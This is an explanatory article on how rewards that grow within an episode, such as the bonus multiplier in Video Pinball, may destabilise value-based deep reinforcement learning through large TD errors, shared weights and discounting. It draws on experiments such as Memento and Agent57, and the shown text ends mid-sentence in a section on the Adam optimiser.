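# Rewards that grow over time as a failure mode of value-based deep reinforcement learning

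## How deep Q-learning estimates value

In the Atari game *Video Pinball*, the player can raise a bonus multiplier that makes each bumper hit worth more points, and the multiplier does not reset until the player loses a life. A good game therefore starts with small rewards and ends with large ones. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) argues that this pattern may cause problems for agents that learn by predicting future score, because prediction errors tend to grow with the size of the predicted values. The high-scoring end of the game can then dominate training, even though the agent cannot reach it without the skills for the low-scoring start.

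Deep Q-learning is the best-known method of value-based deep reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. At each time step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the task then moves to a new state. In an Atari game, the state is the last few screen images, an action might be a joystick move, and the reward is the change in score. One run through the task from start to finish is an episode, and the rule the agent uses to pick actions is its policy.

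An agent that grabbed whatever paid most right now would play badly. The quantity to maximise is instead the return, the sum of all the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$: a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting keeps the return finite in a task that might never end. Setting $\gamma = 0.99$ is also equivalent to assuming a 1% chance that the interaction stops at each step, which gives the agent a horizon of around 100 steps.

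In Atari, 100 steps take less than seven seconds of play, because the standard agents choose an action on every fourth frame and the games run at 60 frames a second. A reward one minute away counts for roughly 0.0001 of its face value.

The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning aims at the action values of the best possible policy. Once the agent has those, acting well is easy, because it only has to take the action with the highest value in each state. (During training it also takes random actions some of the time, since otherwise it would never find out whether its other options are better than they look.)

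### The Q-learning update

The best policy's action values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. On average, the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning turns this condition into a rule for correcting guesses. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it changes a single entry:

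$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Each update moves the entry towards $y$, the training target. The bracketed term, target minus current estimate, is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that error one update removes. If the step ends the episode, there is no next state, so the target is just the reward.

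Suppose a pinball agent can flip or wait, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and the table entry for flipping in the current state is 50. The agent flips, the ball hits a bumper for 10 points, and the best entry for the next state is 60. The target is $10 + 0.99 \times 60 = 69.4$, so the TD error is 19.4 and the entry rises by 1.94 to 51.94. Late in the game, suppose a similar step occurs after the multiplier has made the rewards and entries ten times as large. The target is then 694, the error is 194, and the entry rises by 19.4, from 500 to 519.4. Both entries rise by the same proportion. Because each entry is stored separately, the larger correction doesn't change the small entries elsewhere in the table.

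The target combines the observed reward with the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. Researchers call this bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn from every step. The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and use the return that followed, which avoids relying on estimates but delays learning and makes the targets noisier.

Q-learning updates each state's value using the estimate for the next state, so information about a reward moves backwards through the task one state at a time. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a corridor of three states with a reward of 1 at the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$, a step size of 1 and a table full of zeros. The last state's entry becomes 1 in the first episode, the middle state's becomes 0.9 in the second, and the first state's becomes 0.81 in the third. An early state's value therefore depends on a series of later estimates,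 and errors in those estimates can spread back to it. With a table, these errors eventually disappear, because Q-learning provably converges to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

### From a table to a network

A table works for a corridor, but an Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels in up to 128 colours, and a table would treat two screens that differ in one pixel as unrelated. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) called the approach "totally impractical" because it estimates each value separately, and they trained a neural network instead. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs an estimated value for each available action. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih,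 Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) reported a larger version that learned 49 Atari games with the same settings and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. The layer sizes they list give this network about 1.7 million weights, the adjustable numbers, written $\theta$, that replace the table.

Training starts from a measure of how wrong the network is on one remembered step, the squared loss:

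$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( y - Q(s,a;\theta) \right)^2$$

where $y$ is the training target. The gradient of this loss tells, for each weight, how quickly the loss would change if that weight rose a little. The update then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left( y - Q(s,a;\theta) \right) \nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

The bracket is the TD error again, so for a given gradient, an error ten times as large changes the weights by ten times as much. This makes the step size harder to choose than it is for a table. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that a suitable step size is hard to pick without knowing how large the loss will be, and that a very large update can move a deep network's weights into a region where its errors are high.

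The 2015 agent reduced the problem by clipping every reward to the range from -1 to 1 and clipping the TD error to the same range before each update. The drawback of clipping errors is that a huge error changes the estimate no more than a modest one. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) reports what looks like this effect, though not in *Video Pinball*. In one state the TD error was about -10 after some outcomes and about +299 after others, yet both moved the estimate by similar amounts, and the estimate made no progress towards its correct value.

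Two further devices keep the training steady. The first is the replay memory, which stores DQN's experience (state, action, reward, next state) and supplies small random batches for training. Random batches help because neural networks learn best from varied examples, and consecutive moments of a game look nearly alike. The 2015 agent kept the most recent million frames and drew 32 at a time. Replay lets the agent use each experience in many updates. It also weakens a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe, in which an agent whose highest-valued action is currently to move left collects data mostly from the left-hand side and then trains mostly on that data. The draw is uniform, so a step from the low-reward opening of a game is as likely to be selected as a step from its high-reward end, but without clipping the two can change the weights by very different amounts.

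The other device is the target network. Since the target $y$ contains an estimate for the next state, it also depends on the network's weights. Consecutive screens look alike, so an update that raises the estimate for one state often raises the estimates for the next state too. This raises the target, so the first estimate has to rise again to match it. To slow this loop, the 2015 agent computes its targets with a second copy of the network. The copy's weights stay fixed for a set number of updates, then are replaced with the current ones. The targets change only at these refreshes, and between them the task reduces to ordinary supervised learning, as Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) note in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*.

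Baird's counterexample, a toy problem from 1995, shows how badly bootstrapping can go wrong when an agent approximates values instead of storing them in a table. The problem has seven states and gives no reward, so every true value is zero. The agent's approximator, a linear formula with eight weights, can represent these values exactly. Yet when the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy generated, the standard update makes the weights grow without bound.

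In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) calls bootstrapping with a moving neural approximator the central difficulty of DQN, and the difficulty persists in later versions of the algorithm. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) removed both the replay memory and the target network. They added normalisation layers inside the network, collected experience from many games in parallel, and matched much more complicated agents on several benchmarks, so neither device is essential. But in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) still describe the training of deep Q-learning as "notoriously unstable", and they identify a self-reinforcing trap triggered by rewards as one of the causes.

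### One set of weights for every state

A table entry belongs to one state and one action. A network's weights serve all of them, so an update for one pair moves the estimates for others. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived how far. If the agent trains on the pair $(s,a)$ and the TD error there is $\delta$, the estimate for some other pair $(\bar s, \bar a)$ changes by approximately

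$$\Delta Q(\bar s, \bar a) \approx \alpha \, k \, \delta, \qquad k = \nabla_\theta Q(\bar s, \bar a)^{\top} \, \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

The number $k$ measures the overlap between the two gradients, or how much the two estimates depend on the same weights in the same direction. In a table, $k$ is zero between any two different entries, so updating one leaves the others unchanged, but in a network $k$ is usually nonzero.

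Suppose that $\alpha k = 0.01$ between the late and early pinball states, a tenth of the step size in the worked example. The late state's error of 194 then shifts the early state's estimate by 1.94, as much as the early state's own update did. The early state's error of 19.4 shifts the late state's estimate of 500 by only 0.19.

Spillover is often welcome. It is how a network makes sensible estimates for screens that it has never processed before, and if the early estimate happened to be too low, the shift of 1.94 would have improved it. The trouble comes when an update at one state has too much influence on the outputs at others, which *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) links to instability under the name of interference. (Usage varies a little: Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, apply the word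 to helpful effects too and distinguish constructive from destructive interference.)

Whether training on one part of a game helps or harms the agent's value estimates elsewhere seems to depend on the game. Fedus and colleagues split Atari games into segments by the player's current score, trained an agent on one segment at a time, and measured the change in TD errors in the others. In *Pong*, training on any segment generally lowered the errors everywhere. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it raised the errors in every other segment they examined. In *Breakout*, training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse, which matters for games like *Video Pinball*.

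In supervised learning, someone who trains a network to predict house prices has the prices before training begins, so they can rescale them by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that a reinforcement learner usually has no such data in advance, and that the size of its targets can change as its policy improves. Early in training on *Video Pinball*, an agent loses the ball before the multiplier has climbed very far, so its replay memory contains no evidence of how large the targets will become.

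## What progressive rewards are and what they are not

Dann and Thangarajah call the pattern in *Video Pinball* "reward progressivity". They define progressive rewards as rewards that tend to increase in magnitude over time within an episode. The increase does not have to be strict, so a task can qualify even if it gives an occasional large reward near the start. Since the definition refers to magnitude, growing penalties count too.

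Whether rewards grow also depends on how the agent plays. A pinball agent that never raises the multiplier earns small rewards throughout the game.

### When growing rewards should cause harm

Dann and Thangarajah expect trouble mainly when two further conditions hold. First, the agent can reach the late phase only by playing the early phase well. Second, from the starting state, the large rewards lie beyond the agent's effective horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

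A made-up task shows why the horizon matters. It lasts 2,000 steps, with a reward of 1 at each of the first 1,000 steps and 100 at each of the rest. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return from the first step is about 100.4, of which only 0.4 comes from the late phase. The return from step 1,001 is about 10,000, so a network has to output values about a hundred times as large at the start of the late phase as at the start of the early one. If the early phase lasts only 50 steps, the late rewards are discounted less when measured from the first step. The return from that step is then about 6,100, and the two values differ by less than a factor of two.

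This task requires no skill because the agent gets the points whatever it does. If a mistake in the first 1,000 steps ended the episode, the long version would meet both conditions.

The agent's discount factor $\gamma$ sets its horizon, so the same task can meet the condition for one agent but not another. Dann and Thangarajah used $\gamma = 0.99^{1/3}$, or about 0.9967, which gives a horizon of around 300 steps (20 seconds of Atari play). With $\gamma = 0.999$, the hundredfold gap in the made-up task falls to less than threefold, but the agent then has to predict rewards a thousand steps away.

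Some recent work uses "progressive" differently. *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a reward that starts with simple criteria and moves on to harder ones, so that a model learns basic behaviour first. This is a kind of curriculum, and it doesn't require the rewards to grow.

### Other problems of scale

Reward scales differ enormously between games. A point in *Pong* is worth 1 or -1, while a single ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can be worth 1,600. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) show in *Return-based Scaling* that the size of the training loss can differ between Atari games by ten orders of magnitude. This makes it hard to use one step size for every game, but dividing each game's rewards by its own constant solves much of this problem. The division does not reduce progressivity, however. If a pinball bumper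 gives 10 points early in the game and 100 points late, dividing by 100 turns these rewards into 0.1 and 1, and the late reward is still ten times the early one.

A single game can also mix large and small rewards in no particular order. Suppose the 2,000 rewards of the made-up task are shuffled. The average reward is 50.5, so the expected return is close to 5,050 for most of the episode, and no long stretch of the task has tiny values. Shuffled rewards can still be hard to learn from. Schaul and colleagues compare a smooth sequence of returns with the same returns in shuffled order. The variance is identical, but the shuffled version can contain large, sudden jumps in value, which are difficult for a network to fit when consecutive states look alike. This difficulty is spread over the whole episode, whereas progressive rewards put the early phase at risk.

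Returns can also grow during training while the rewards stay the same size. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step that it keeps a pole upright, again with $\gamma = 0.99$. Its return from the start is 9.6 if it drops the pole after 10 steps, and 100 if it never drops it. Its targets therefore grow about tenfold as it improves. In *Video Pinball* both kinds of growth occur, since a better agent reaches higher multipliers. To tell them apart, one can freeze the policy and plot its rewards against time within the episode. The plot is flat for the pole agent and should slope upwards for a competent pinball agent.

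### Values that grow without any rewards

Value estimates can grow even when every reward is zero, as they do in Baird's counterexample. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, blame such failures on the "deadly triad" of function approximation (using shared weights instead of a table), bootstrapping and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from data that another policy generated). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that divergence is possible only when all three are combined. Its example of a safe pair is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that combined bootstrapping with function approximation but learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating. As Bista points out, deep Q-learning has all three elements, since its replay memory contains steps that older policies took.

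The simplest illustration has two states and one weight, $w$. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, take it from earlier work by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. State 1 leads to state 2, all rewards are zero, and the agent estimates the two values as $w$ and $2w$. The correct weight is therefore 0. Suppose that the agent only ever updates state 1. The training target is $\gamma \times 2w$, so the TD error is

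$$2\gamma w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, so a weight that starts at 1 reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates. Each correction to state 1 raises the estimate for state 2 by twice as much, so the target rises faster than the estimate. If the agent updated each state in proportion to how often it visited that state, the many updates at state 2 would pull $w$ back to zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses nearly the same problem and calls the correct answer a "repelling equilibrium" because any small error pushes the weight further from it.

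Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice by running variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings for each game. They clipped the rewards and used $\gamma = 0.99$, so no true value could exceed 100. Some estimates exceeded 100, sometimes by a very large margin, and the paper calls this soft divergence. But no run diverged without limit, and in many runs the inflated estimates later shrank to plausible sizes.

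With progressive rewards, by contrast, the large late estimates may be accurate. Comparing the estimates with the returns that follow shows which problem an agent has, though it can have both.

### The definition applied to real cases

Dann and Thangarajah give compound investing as an example. An investor who earns a steady percentage and reinvests it makes a larger gain in each period, and an investor who loses the starting stake never reaches the large gains. Whether investing meets the horizon condition depends on the rate of growth. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a gain by $\gamma$, while compounding multiplies the gain itself by $1 + g$, where $g$ is the growth per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two effects cancel when growth is about 1% per step. If growth is 0.5%, the gain after 1,000 steps is 147 times the first one, but from the start it counts for only 0.6% as much.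 If growth is 2%, later gains count for more than earlier ones even after discounting, so the start of the task has large values too.

*Video Pinball* fits the definition well, with some complications. Atari describes several versions of the game, including Game 1, in which bumper values accumulate for the entire game, and Game 3, in which they reset with each new ball. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, which documents the usual Atari benchmark, lists modes 0 and 2 for the game, with 0 as the default. If mode 0 is Game 1, as seems likely from the numbering, the agent keeps its accumulated bumper values after losing a ball, and they can grow over all three balls. The game also has a special target that lights up for four seconds and is worth 1,000 points. Atari's rules don't tie this target to the late phase of the game, so rewards tend to grow but do not always increase. Dann and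 Thangarajah also built two cleaner test games, Ponglantis and Exponential Pong, in which the growth is extreme.

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the player can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing an energy pill. The scoring table on Atari Online's *Ms. Pac-Man* page gives 200 points for the first ghost, then 400, 800 and 1,600, compared with 10 for a dot. The player has to catch three ghosts before the fourth is worth 1,600, so the rewards are progressive. But Dann and Thangarajah treat the game as a borderline case because the rewards come so close together. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fourth catch four seconds (60 steps) after the pill still has a discounted value of about 875 points when the player swallows the pill. The large reward is therefore well within the horizon, and agents trained on unclipped rewards do learn to hunt the ghosts.

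The fruit in the same table may be a better example, with values ranging from 100 points for a cherry to 5,000 for a banana. If the more valuable fruit appears in later mazes, as the order of the list suggests, that progression is much slower and could lie beyond the horizon.

In the puzzle game *2048*, rewards grow as the player builds larger tiles, but discounting can make the large rewards worth less at the start than the small ones. The player slides numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 grid. When two tiles of value $v$ meet, they merge into one of value $2v$ and the player earns $2v$ points. After each move the game adds a new tile, which is a 2 with probability 0.9 and a 4 otherwise (Guei, 2022, *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*). The new tiles add 2.2 on average, so a tile of 2,048 takes around 930 moves to build. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 2,048 points for completing it are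 worth 0.18 points at the start of the game, less than the 4 points for merging two 2s. The game ends when the grid is full and no move is possible, so the player must also handle the small tiles well to reach the large ones.

However, the average reward grows much more slowly than the largest one. Suppose every new tile is a 2. Building a 64-tile then takes 32 new tiles and earns 320 points, or 10 per new tile, while building a 2048-tile takes 1,024 new tiles and earns 20,480 points, or 20 per new tile. The largest reward has grown 32-fold but the average has only doubled, because half of the merges on the way to 2,048 still earn just 4 points. Dann and Thangarajah's definition does not specify whether the largest or the average reward should count. What matters for a value-based agent is how much the action values grow, and by that standard *2048* is probably a milder case than its doubling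 tiles suggest.

The discount factor also matters. *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (2021) defines the value of a state as the sum of future rewards without discounting, so distant rewards count as much as immediate ones. Guei's best program, which builds on this method, averages 625,377 points and makes a 32,768-tile in 72% of games. Its results show that a value-based learner can cope with rewards that span four orders of magnitude, but they are not evidence about deep networks, because the program stores its values in n-tuple networks, which are essentially lookup tables for small patterns of tiles.

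Progressive rewards can also arise by accident. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, describes a two-player game on a 10 by 10 grid in which agents paint the tiles they stand on and can lock a tile so the opponent cannot take it back. A reward meant to encourage locking had a bug: at every step, it gave the agent 0.05 points for each lock it had made so far. Every new lock therefore increased the agent's reward at each remaining step. Five locks at step 50 of a 250-step game added 50 points by the end, while gaining a tile added 0.1. Singh fixed the bug by giving 0.5 points once for each new lock.

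The buggy agent won only 26.8% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but this is weak evidence that progressive rewards caused the failure. The agent had four other bugs, and Singh's ablations, which undo one fix at a time, do not include the lock bug. Singh also reports episode returns as high as 10,000, which are hard to reconcile with a lock bonus that would give only 1,250 points even to an agent that held all 100 tiles locked from the first step. The agent used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, rather than Q-learning, and it trained on the returns of complete episodes without bootstrapping.

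The bug also fits the two harm conditions poorly. Every game lasts 250 steps, and an agent that acts at random chooses to lock a fifth of the time, so the agent needs little skill to reach the larger rewards. If the number of locks rises steadily and $\gamma = 0.99$, the rewards that contribute most to the discounted return from the first step are those around step 100, at the edge of the horizon.

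The table sets each case against the definition and the two conditions, assuming $\gamma = 0.99$ unless it states otherwise.

| Case | Do rewards grow within an episode? | Does reaching the late phase take good early play? | Do the large rewards start out beyond the horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound investing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if growth is below about 1% per step |
| *Video Pinball* | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Probably |
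| *Ms. Pac-Man* ghost bonus | Yes, in short bursts | Yes | No |
| *2048* | The largest double, the average grows slowly | Yes | Yes |
| *2048* without discounting | The largest double, the average grows slowly | Yes | No |
| *Territory Paint Wars* bug | Yes | Barely | Partly |

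## Why large late rewards can damage early play

Dann and Thangarajah present the danger of progressive rewards as a hypothesis. The argument for it has several steps, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Larger values produce larger errors

Suppose that all of a network's estimates are 1% too low. A late state with a true value of 1,000 then has an error of 10, and an early state with a true value of 1 has an error of 0.01. Their squared errors are 100 and 0.0001, a millionfold difference. Reducing the late error from 10 to 9.99 lowers the total squared error by about 0.2, which is 2,000 times as much as eliminating the early error would. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the network's output is proportional to the error, so it is 1,000 times as large for the late state.

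But errors need not stay proportional to values. As the network learns the late states, their errors shrink, and so does their pull. If the early error stays at 1%, the two pulls become equal once the late error falls to 0.001%. Such a small error is hard to reach in a game that involves chance. If a bumper gives either 100 points or nothing depending on the bounce, the targets vary by about 100 points even when the estimate is exactly right, so the TD errors never vanish. In a task without chance, the imbalance would matter mainly just after the agent discovers the late phase.

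Schaul and colleagues warn that the first reward much larger than all earlier ones can cause an enormous update unless the agent adjusts its scale before learning from that reward.

Van Hasselt and colleagues studied rare large targets in a small supervised problem, without bootstrapping. A network with three hidden layers of ten units learned to output the values of binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. With plain gradient descent, the best step size was about 0.0003, which avoided harmful jumps on the large example but left the network barely improving on the small numbers in between. With normalised targets, the best step size was ten times larger. Large targets can therefore impair learning on small ones even if no single update does visible damage, because they require a smaller step size.

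### The lower layers amplify the difference

Van Hasselt and colleagues also show that the effect of target size is worse than proportional in most of the network. A deep network usually ends in a linear layer:

$$f(x) = w^{\top} h_\theta(x) + b$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is a list of features that the lower layers compute using their weights $\theta$, and $w$ holds the weights of the last layer. Write $\delta = y - f(x)$ for the error and $J_\theta(x)$ for the derivatives of the features with respect to $\theta$. Gradient descent on the squared loss then gives two updates:

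$$\Delta w = \alpha\,\delta\,h_\theta(x), \qquad \Delta\theta = \alpha\,\delta\,J_\theta(x)^{\top} w$$

If every target is multiplied by $c$, the network can fit the new targets with the same features by multiplying $w$ and $b$ by $c$. The same percentage error is now $c$ times as large, so $\Delta w$ grows by a factor of $c$, which is appropriate because $w$ is also $c$ times as large. But $\Delta\theta$ contains the product of $\delta$ and $w$, so it grows by a factor of $c^2$, even though the lower layers need no larger changes than before.

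Suppose a network has one feature with a value of 0.5, a weight of 2 and no bias, so it predicts 1. If the target is 1.1, the error is 0.1 and the signal passed down to the feature is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the target and the weight are both 1,000 times as large, the error is 100 and the signal is 100 × 2,000 = 200,000. Raising the feature from 0.5 to 0.55 would correct the prediction in both cases, but the signal is a million times as large in the second. Van Hasselt and colleagues remark that each doubling of the targets quadruples the lower layers' updates "for no clear reason".

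The derivation compares two separate networks, but with progressive rewards a single network must fit both small and large values. If early and late states rely on the same features, they share the large weights in $w$. The updates for early states then grow too, and late updates are about $c$ times as large as early ones, rather than $c^2$ times. If late states have their own features with large weights, the factor can approach $c^2$. So if the percentage errors are equal and the features are of similar size, a thousandfold difference in value makes late updates between a thousand and a million times as large as early ones.

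Reward size has a large effect on gradients in Atari, though the evidence here comes only from comparing different games. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical gradient size for each of 57 games, using Double DQN (a variant of DQN with a modified training target). For 95% of games, these sizes spanned almost four orders of magnitude with reward clipping and more than six without it.

### Shared weights carry the change to early states

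A large update for a late state can harm early play only if the value estimates for late and early states depend on the same weights. If $\alpha k = 0.01$, then by the formula of Achiam and colleagues an error of 10 moves an early estimate by 0.1, a tenth of the early state's value of 1. The agent chooses by comparing the estimates for the early actions, so a shift that raises them all equally does no harm. The choice changes only if the shifts differ between actions by more than the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best action.

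Shared weights can help as well as harm, so it takes experiments to find out which effect is larger in practice. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a "generalization dilemma".

The most direct evidence comes from the Memento experiment by Fedus and colleagues. They trained an agent until its score stopped improving, then trained a second agent that began every episode from the position where the first had got stuck. The second agent had its own weights, so its learning could not damage the first agent's play earlier in the game. If the second agent made further progress, interference might have held the first one back.

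In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player explores a series of rooms, the original agent was Rainbow, a DQN with several improvements, plus a bonus for exploration. It stalled at 6,600 points. The Memento agent, launched from that position, reached as much as 14,500. It passed the plateau whether it started with a copy of the original weights or with random ones. Neither longer training nor a larger network got the original agent past 6,600. Its replay memory already contained experience from beyond that point, so a failure to explore doesn't explain the plateau either.

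Fedus and colleagues then repeated the experiment across the Atari suite, without the exploration bonus:

| Change to the agent | Median improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Rainbow, Memento agent from one starting position | 25.0% |
| Rainbow, Memento agent from several starting positions | 11.9% |
| Rainbow, twice the training | 3.3% |
| Rainbow, twice the network capacity | 7.4% |
| DQN, Memento agent from one starting position | 17% |

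The Rainbow Memento agent improved the score in 75% of games. It needed 5 million frames to match the median gain the original agent made in 200 million extra frames.

These numbers are good evidence that learning about late states can prevent progress in deep Q-learning, but weaker evidence that large rewards are the cause. Rainbow predicts values over a fixed range (-10 to 10 for the method it borrows, according to Dann and Thangarajah), so it almost certainly trained on clipped rewards. If so, the interference must have come mostly from differences between the screens and skills involved. The Memento agent also plays only beyond the plateau, while an ordinary agent must replay the opening in every episode, so extra practice may explain part of the gain.

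A DeepMind experiment in *Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) comes closer to testing reward size. It used an earlier agent, Never Give Up, in which one network estimates values for a whole family of policies. Some policies are trained only on the task's reward, while others also receive a bonus for reaching new states. The researchers tested the agent in a 15 by 15 room where collecting a single coin earned 1 point and ended the episode. As they raised the bonus, the values for the exploring policies became much larger than the value of the coin, and the policy meant to collect the coin failed more often. Using separate networks for the two kinds of reward made the agent far more robust. In the full Agent57 system, removing this separation lowered performance by more than 20% on a set of ten difficult games.

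The hypothesis predicts this when large and small values share weights. But the two policies also needed opposite behaviour, since an explorer does best by avoiding the coin and visiting the rest of the room. Badia and colleagues note that the problem would not arise if the episode continued after the agent took the coin, so the difference in scale was not enough to cause the problem by itself.

### Worse early play cuts off the late phase

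A reinforcement learner collects its own data, so if its early play gets worse, it reaches the late phase less often. In ordinary supervised learning, a network that neglects small targets still receives the same data.

A small loss of accuracy can sharply reduce how often an agent reaches the late phase. Suppose that getting there takes 100 correct decisions in a row. An agent that gets each one right 99% of the time reaches the late phase in 37% of episodes. If its accuracy falls to 97%, it does so in only 5%.

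This also limits the damage, because with fewer late experiences in the replay memory, the late phase influences training less and the early estimates can recover. The agent then reaches the late phase again, and the cycle can repeat. The argument therefore predicts a stall or an oscillation rather than a complete collapse. Dann and Thangarajah infer such a stall from the errors of one agent in Exponential Pong.

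Fedus and colleagues found a related cycle in *Montezuma's Revenge* when they tracked which parts of the game Rainbow drew from its replay memory. At first Rainbow trained almost entirely on the opening, because it had not found anything else. Later it trained on several parts at once, and eventually it alternated between them. Rainbow uses prioritised replay, which draws steps with large TD errors more often. With progressive rewards and no clipping, steps from the late phase would presumably produce larger updates and also be drawn more often. Uniform sampling avoids the second effect but doesn't guarantee a balanced mixture, because, as Fedus and colleagues point out, an agent may linger at the edge of what it knows and fill the memory with experience from there.

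A plateau alone is not evidence of this loop, because an agent can also stall when it never tries the right action or when the next part of the game is harder. Stronger evidence would be that the agent's value estimates for early play get worse after it discovers large rewards, and recover once those rewards are no longer in its data.

### Discounting hides the cost of early mistakes

If an agent could tell that an early mistake would cost it the whole late phase, the early values would be large as well, and their errors would carry weight in training. Discounting removes most of this information. A reward of size $R$ that lies $n$ steps away is worth $\gamma^n R$ now, which falls below 1 when

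$$n > \frac{\ln R}{-\ln \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1,000 that is about 687 steps away, or 46 seconds of Atari play, is worth the same as one point now. If the reward is further away than that, the agent should prefer the single point.

| Discount factor | Approximate horizon in steps | Delay at which a reward of 1,000 is worth 1 | Same delay in Atari play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 687 steps | 46 seconds |
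| 0.9967 | 300 | 2,062 steps | 2.3 minutes |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,904 steps | 7.7 minutes |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 69,074 steps | 77 minutes |

The made-up task described earlier has 1,000 rewards of 1 followed by 1,000 rewards of 100. If any mistake ends the episode, a mistake at the first step loses 101,000 points, and one at the start of the late phase loses 100,000. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent values these losses at about 100 and 10,000, so it treats the first mistake as a hundred times less serious, even though it loses slightly more points.

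Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 would almost eliminate the imbalance, since the values at the start of the two phases would be about 87,000 and 95,000. But deep Q-learning tends to become unstable with such long horizons.

Badia and colleagues tested $\gamma = 0.9999$ in R2D2, a DQN-family agent with a memory that collects experience from many copies of a game. With this setting, R2D2 beat the human baseline in *Skiing*, where the reward arrives only at the end of a run and depends on the time taken, including a five-second penalty for every missed gate. An agent with a short horizon is unlikely to connect a missed gate with that final reward. But across the full set of Atari games, the same setting made R2D2 "very unstable" and lowered its scores.

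Agent57 therefore chooses its discount factor by trial and error. At the start of each episode, a controller picks one of 32 combinations of discount factor and exploration bonus, favouring those that have recently scored well. The discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999. In *Skiing* the controller soon settled on a high one, while in *Gravitar* and several other games it started with low ones and moved to higher ones during training. This controller made Agent57 the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games, although *Skiing* took 78 billion frames. Badia and colleagues attribute the slow progress in *Skiing* to the high variance of returns under a long horizon.

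Dann and Thangarajah do not consider this a general solution, because the controller switches to a lower discount factor in games where learning becomes unstable. A progressive task could need a long horizon even though the long horizon makes learning unstable.

Large late rewards could damage early play even if training were stable. Once the agent takes them into account, immediate rewards may be too small by comparison to learn from. In the made-up task with $\gamma = 0.9999$, one early point is about 0.001% of the value at the start, so the network would have to be extremely accurate to tell that an action earns one point more than another. The agent may therefore have to learn the early phase from the late rewards alone, but it must already play that phase well to receive any of them.

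### Is it wrong to favour high stakes?

Dann and Thangarajah concede that the imbalance is "rational in one sense", since accuracy usually matters more when there is more to gain or lose. An investor, for example, should take more care over a million dollars than over a hundred. If a network cannot represent every value exactly, it seems reasonable for it to use its capacity on the decisions with the most at stake.

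That is not sensible in a progressive task, because the agent's early decisions affect its chance of reaching the later ones, where more seems to be at stake. The early decisions only seem less important because of discounting. As the made-up task shows, an early mistake can lose more undiscounted points than a late one.

The squared loss also penalises errors in value whether or not they lead to wrong decisions. If every action in a late state is worth 1,000, the choice between them doesn't matter, but a 1% error there still contributes a million times as much loss as a 1% error in a state worth 1.

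### Adam, Huber loss and gradient clipping

Many agents use the Adam optimiser rather than plain gradient descent, and Adam does remove some effects of scale. For each weight, it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. It then changes the weight by

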